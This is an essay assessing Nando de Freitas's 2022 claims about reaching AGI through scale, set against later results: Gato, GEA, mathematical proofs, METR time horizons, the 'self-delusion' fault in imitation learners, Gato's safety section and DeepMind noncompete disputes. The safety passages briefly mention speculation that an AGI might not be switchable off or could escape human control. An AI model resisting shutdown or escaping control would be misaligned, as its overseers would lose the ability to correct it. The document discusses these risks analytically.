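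Szot and colleagues at Apple took the same approach with GEA, the Generalist Embodied Agent, in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024). They started from a language model that could already interpret images and gave it a common set of action tokens for robot arms, games, navigation and phone screens. It learned first from recorded demonstrations and then from its own attempts in simulators. Training on several domains together helped, and so did the simulator practice, which Gato never had. These results support the idea that experience transfers between tasks, which Gato's results had left in doubt.

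Both systems are evidence for de Freitas's belief that one kind of network can both talk and act. Neither came close to the physical competence of a person, who can make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Symbols, proofs and tools

De Freitas's claim that big networks have no trouble with symbols looked weak when Gato and DALL-E 2 were muddling captions and coloured cubes. Mathematics has since provided a much harder test, because a proof can require a long chain of symbolic reasoning that one bad step can invalidate. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased model in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

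Marcus answered evidence like this in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), where he argued that leading systems improved partly because they could write and run code. A code interpreter applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, so in his view these systems combine neural networks with the symbolic methods he had recommended for decades.

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, help separate the two contributions. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with systems that relied on symbolic software, including Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet access. The symbolic software had been useful,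 but the language models did not need it at that level.

Models still benefit from tools, as Marcus is entitled to point out. A model that runs its program and reads the error message will beat one that must imagine the result. But the model writes the program and decides what to do with the output, which fits de Freitas's description of symbols as "tools in the world" rather well. The evidence now strongly favours de Freitas's narrower claim that AI does not need hand-built symbolic machinery inside it.

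### Marcus's verdict of 2025

In December 2025, after NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, Marcus declared in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that he had been right in 2022. He wrote that models were still unreliable, that most companies were getting little return from them, and that more and more leading researchers agreed scaling would not be enough. Even Sutton, he added, had used his keynote to express serious concerns about the current approach. Marcus called for neurosymbolic AI, models of the world and work on causality.

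His timing was unfortunate. In January 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the models of November 2025 felt like an "inflection point", after which many harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. The bend in OpenAI's pretraining record came in February, and by the end of the year AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Marcus's verdict on the slogan is defensible, because OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 came mainly from a new kind of training, and scaling alone was not enough. But the verdict was badly wrong about where large neural networks were heading. The 2026 gains came from the same broad programme, with more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, and tool use was the only part of his alternative that had an obvious role.

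### Checkable and open-ended tasks

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known overall measure. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

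METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, recent progress is more impressive than earlier progress.

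Models have done worse on work without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

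Everyday work inside AI companies may be closer to the second kind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a benchmark-based estimate for September 2026 with OpenAI's internal data, this time requiring 80% success. The benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, but OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark-based estimate extrapolates from another index and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. AI can also be very useful without finishing whole jobs alone. Kahn reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, mainly because of AI, with a plausible range from a 30% speed-up to a tripling.

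The gap matters because AGI has to handle both kinds of task. The training method would be expected to produce roughly this gap, since reinforcement learning works best where software can tell success from failure. Adding parameters doesn't provide a way to tell them apart, so the narrow reading offers no obvious remedy. Nobody has yet shown a way of rewarding good judgement that works as well as checking a proof. A defender of the broad reading can call this one more data problem, and METR did find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

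## What de Freitas has said about safety, risk and AGI

De Freitas put "safer" on his list of remaining work without explaining what it would take. A more specific technical report, which he had co-written about seven months earlier, describes a fault in agents that learn from recordings, one that neither more data nor a larger model removes.

### How a model can mislead itself

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that a model that has learned to predict an expert cannot, in general, take the expert's place. The five lead authors belonged to DeepMind's safety analysis group. De Freitas was 18th of 19 authors, so the paper is weak evidence of his own priorities, but he and Scott Reed, another author, went on to build an agent of the kind it warns about.

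Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on recordings of many such rounds, with the prize in each box half the time. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model predicts these rounds as well as anything could. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize.

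Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. Suppose it picks box 1 at random. In every recording where someone opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, when the true chance is one half. It has treated its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

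The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. Ordinary conditioning updates beliefs about θ like this:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. That is good evidence when the expert acted, because the expert knew θ. It is worthless when the model acted without knowing θ, so the corrected update drops it:

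P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a), from the mathematics of causation, marks an action imposed from outside the process that produced the recordings. The model may still learn from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action. In the example, the chance of a prize in box 1 stays at one half until the box is open.

The fault is more harmful when a task has many steps. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with machine 3. The probability it should then give to machine 3 being the best works out as follows:

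| | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| If machine 3 then pays nothing | 33% | 8% |
| If machine 3 then pays out | 82% | 43% |

In the left-hand column, the model ends up more confident in machine 3 than at the start, even though it loses. It then tends to choose machine 3 again and treat that choice as further evidence. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, the deluded model played machine 3 nineteen times, although it paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. In another run it mostly played machine 2, and in a third it happened to settle on the best machine. With the correction, all three runs tried more machines early on and ended up mostly playing the best one. Three runs of each kind is a tiny sample, but the difference follows from the arithmetic.

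### Why recordings are not enough

The correction is simple to work out on paper, where the probabilities are known, but a neural network has to learn it. Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method in which the model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own action, which may differ. The expert reveals what it would have done at that point, and the model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The episode continues from the model's action, so the model learns what an expert would do after the model's own mistakes.

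This needs an expert available throughout training, and recordings can't substitute for one. If the expert in a recording opened box 2 and the model picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what should happen next. Switching to another recording that starts with box 1 is worse, because the prize is in box 1 in all of those, and the model would learn the false lesson. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and pointed out that the bias remains however much data is available and however expressive the model is.

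Gato learned from recordings alone, but the problem probably had little effect, because it nearly disappears when the input shows which task the model faces. An Atari screen usually makes the game obvious, and a demonstration at the start of the sequence helps further. On the physical robot, Gato's context covered a single step, so it contained no earlier actions to misread. But de Freitas wanted longer memory, which would keep more of an agent's own past behaviour in its context, so the problem is likely to matter more for the agents he hoped would follow Gato.

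It can also affect conversation. The report opens with an imagined chat in which a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. The assistant's earlier sentence is still in its context, where it looks like any other statement about the menu. Ortega and colleagues added that a model retrained on a collection of its own text would only confirm its biases. This is a problem for using generated text to make up for a shortage of data, unless something outside the model checks the text first.

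All this counts against the narrow reading of the thread, that larger models and more data are enough. It barely weakens the broad reading, because de Freitas's list included "on/offline", and learning online exposes a model to the consequences of its own actions. The reinforcement learning used to train later reasoning models also exposes them to those consequences, on tasks where software can check the result.

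The example also shows why safety is an odd item to list with speed and memory. A model that is too small or too slow does badly on ordinary tests. The model in the box example predicts the recordings as well as possible, so a developer watching the training loss would see nothing wrong. Its fault appears only once it acts.

### The Gato paper and the replies of May 2022

The Gato paper, which de Freitas co-wrote, discusses safety in a section on broader impact. It describes the tools for reducing harm from generalist agents as relatively underdeveloped and calls for more research before anyone deploys such agents. DeepMind was not offering Gato to users, so the team expected no immediate effect on society.

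Some of the paper's concerns are specific to agents that act. People might attribute human qualities to a robot and trust it when it is malfunctioning. Behaviour might also carry over to the wrong setting, such as fighting learned in an arcade game, to use the paper's example. The team hoped for transfer between tasks, and this would be a harmful form of it. Gato transferred what it learned so unevenly that the risk was mostly hypothetical, but it would grow if larger versions worked as intended.

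The paper also warns that technical AGI safety may become harder when one agent can operate many different bodies. It recommends work on learning people's preferences, modelling uncertainty and value alignment (making a system's goals match what people want). On value alignment it cites Stuart Russell, in whose group de Freitas had been a postdoc. It adds that even good technical solutions might not prevent harm if circumstances are unforeseen or oversight is limited. These concerns are sensible, but the paper reports no experiments on them, and because it has 20 authors, it can't show which ones de Freitas felt strongly about.

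After the thread, other AI researchers questioned de Freitas on Twitter. According to Cuthbertson, he replied that "safety is of paramount importance" in developing AGI. He added, "It's probably the biggest challenge we face. Everyone should be thinking about it." He also said that a lack of diversity worried him a lot. He didn't say what kind, but he probably meant diversity among the people who build AI, since he has helped to establish AI education programmes in Africa and Latin America.

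These replies make "The Game is Over!" sound less complacent, but they are also in tension with it. If safety is the biggest challenge and still unsolved, much of the game remains, unless the game is only to build AGI and not to build it safely. De Freitas blurs this distinction in the thread by listing "safer" among the challenges whose solution "will deliver AGI". Progress on safety could help to deliver AGI, since people won't rely on a system that ignores their instructions. But a developer who solved every other challenge on the list and not safety might still have built AGI.

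In his article, Cuthbertson follows the "Far still" exchange with his own background on AGI risk. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that a superintelligent system could replace humans as the dominant form of life, mentions the fear that nobody could switch an AGI off, and describes DeepMind's 2016 work on interrupting agents safely. In the replies Cuthbertson quotes, de Freitas did not mention extinction or say what sort of failure he had in mind.

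### At Microsoft AI

De Freitas moved to Microsoft AI in September 2024. In the Microsoft AI interview, published on 29 January 2025, he describes himself as a vice president and a member of the multimodal team, which works on perception and generation. He gives understanding what an image is about as an example of perception, and "a fully interactive movie or game" as an example of what could be generated.

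That work addresses "more modalities" from his 2022 list. An interactive game also requires the system to generate what the player sees next in response to what the player just did, which Gato's training did not cover.

When asked what changes he expected in the industry, de Freitas said that everything would change, and he called AI "the most transformative thing that humanity has experienced since language". This ranks AI's effects above those of writing, printing and electricity, but it doesn't commit him to a date for AGI or a method of reaching it. The interview doesn't mention AGI.

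De Freitas said AI could give every person a healthier and more meaningful life "if harnessed well". He recalled that as a student, more than 30 years earlier, he had thought the most important thing to do was to understand intelligence and harness it wisely, and he said he still believed this. He had also wanted to know what consciousness is, but he offered no view on whether an AI system could have it.

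The interview was a friendly company profile in a series called "A day in the life", and nobody asked him what harnessing AI badly would look like. The absence of risk from the interview is therefore weak evidence that he had stopped worrying. Microsoft's stated goal is "Humanist Superintelligence", which Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) describes as state-of-the-art AI explicitly designed to serve people, but that is the company's position and not necessarily his.

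De Freitas was much more specific about engineering than about danger. In the 2022 replies and the 2025 interview, he gave no probability of catastrophe and didn't say whether misuse, accidents or a system escaping human control concerned him most. He proposed no regulation and took no position on whether developers should publish their models' weights. He also didn't say what a company should do if it knew how to build AGI but not how to make it safe. That is probably the most important question for someone who thinks the route to AGI is known and safety is the biggest challenge, and it can't be answered with a list of engineering tasks.

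### The noncompete post of March 2025

De Freitas's most concrete demand of an AI company concerned employment contracts. In a post on X, which TechSpot dates to 26 March 2025, he congratulated DeepMind's staff on their new models and then wrote, "Every week one of you reaches out to me in despair". The employees who contacted him wanted to know how to escape their notice periods and their noncompete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival for some time after they leave.

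TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes more of the post. "No American corporation should have that much power, especially in Europe," de Freitas wrote, calling the practice an "abuse of power". He told people not to sign such contracts and suggested that unhappy employees talk to Koray Kavukcuoglu and Douglas Eck, two senior people at DeepMind whom he considered sympathetic.

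Former employees told Business Insider that the noncompetes often lasted six months for people working on projects such as Google's Gemini models, and up to a year for senior researchers. Some received full pay while they waited. One former employee said a year is "forever in AI". Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, because a contract can be standard in an industry and still give employers too much power.

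De Freitas had an obvious interest in the matter, since he worked for a competitor and, by his own account, DeepMind employees were asking him for jobs. That doesn't make his complaint wrong. California, where Google is based, doesn't enforce such clauses, but courts in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, uphold those they consider reasonable.

The post is about corporate power over researchers and isn't a warning about AI risk. Researchers who can leave easily are in a better position to object when they think their employer is being reckless, but de Freitas didn't make that argument in the passages that TechSpot and TechRepublic quote.

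The British government later took up the issue for economic reasons. *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said some companies had gone "too far" and announced legislation to help start-ups hire. Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* says the plan would restrict the use of these clauses to encourage innovation and help growing businesses recruit experienced staff.
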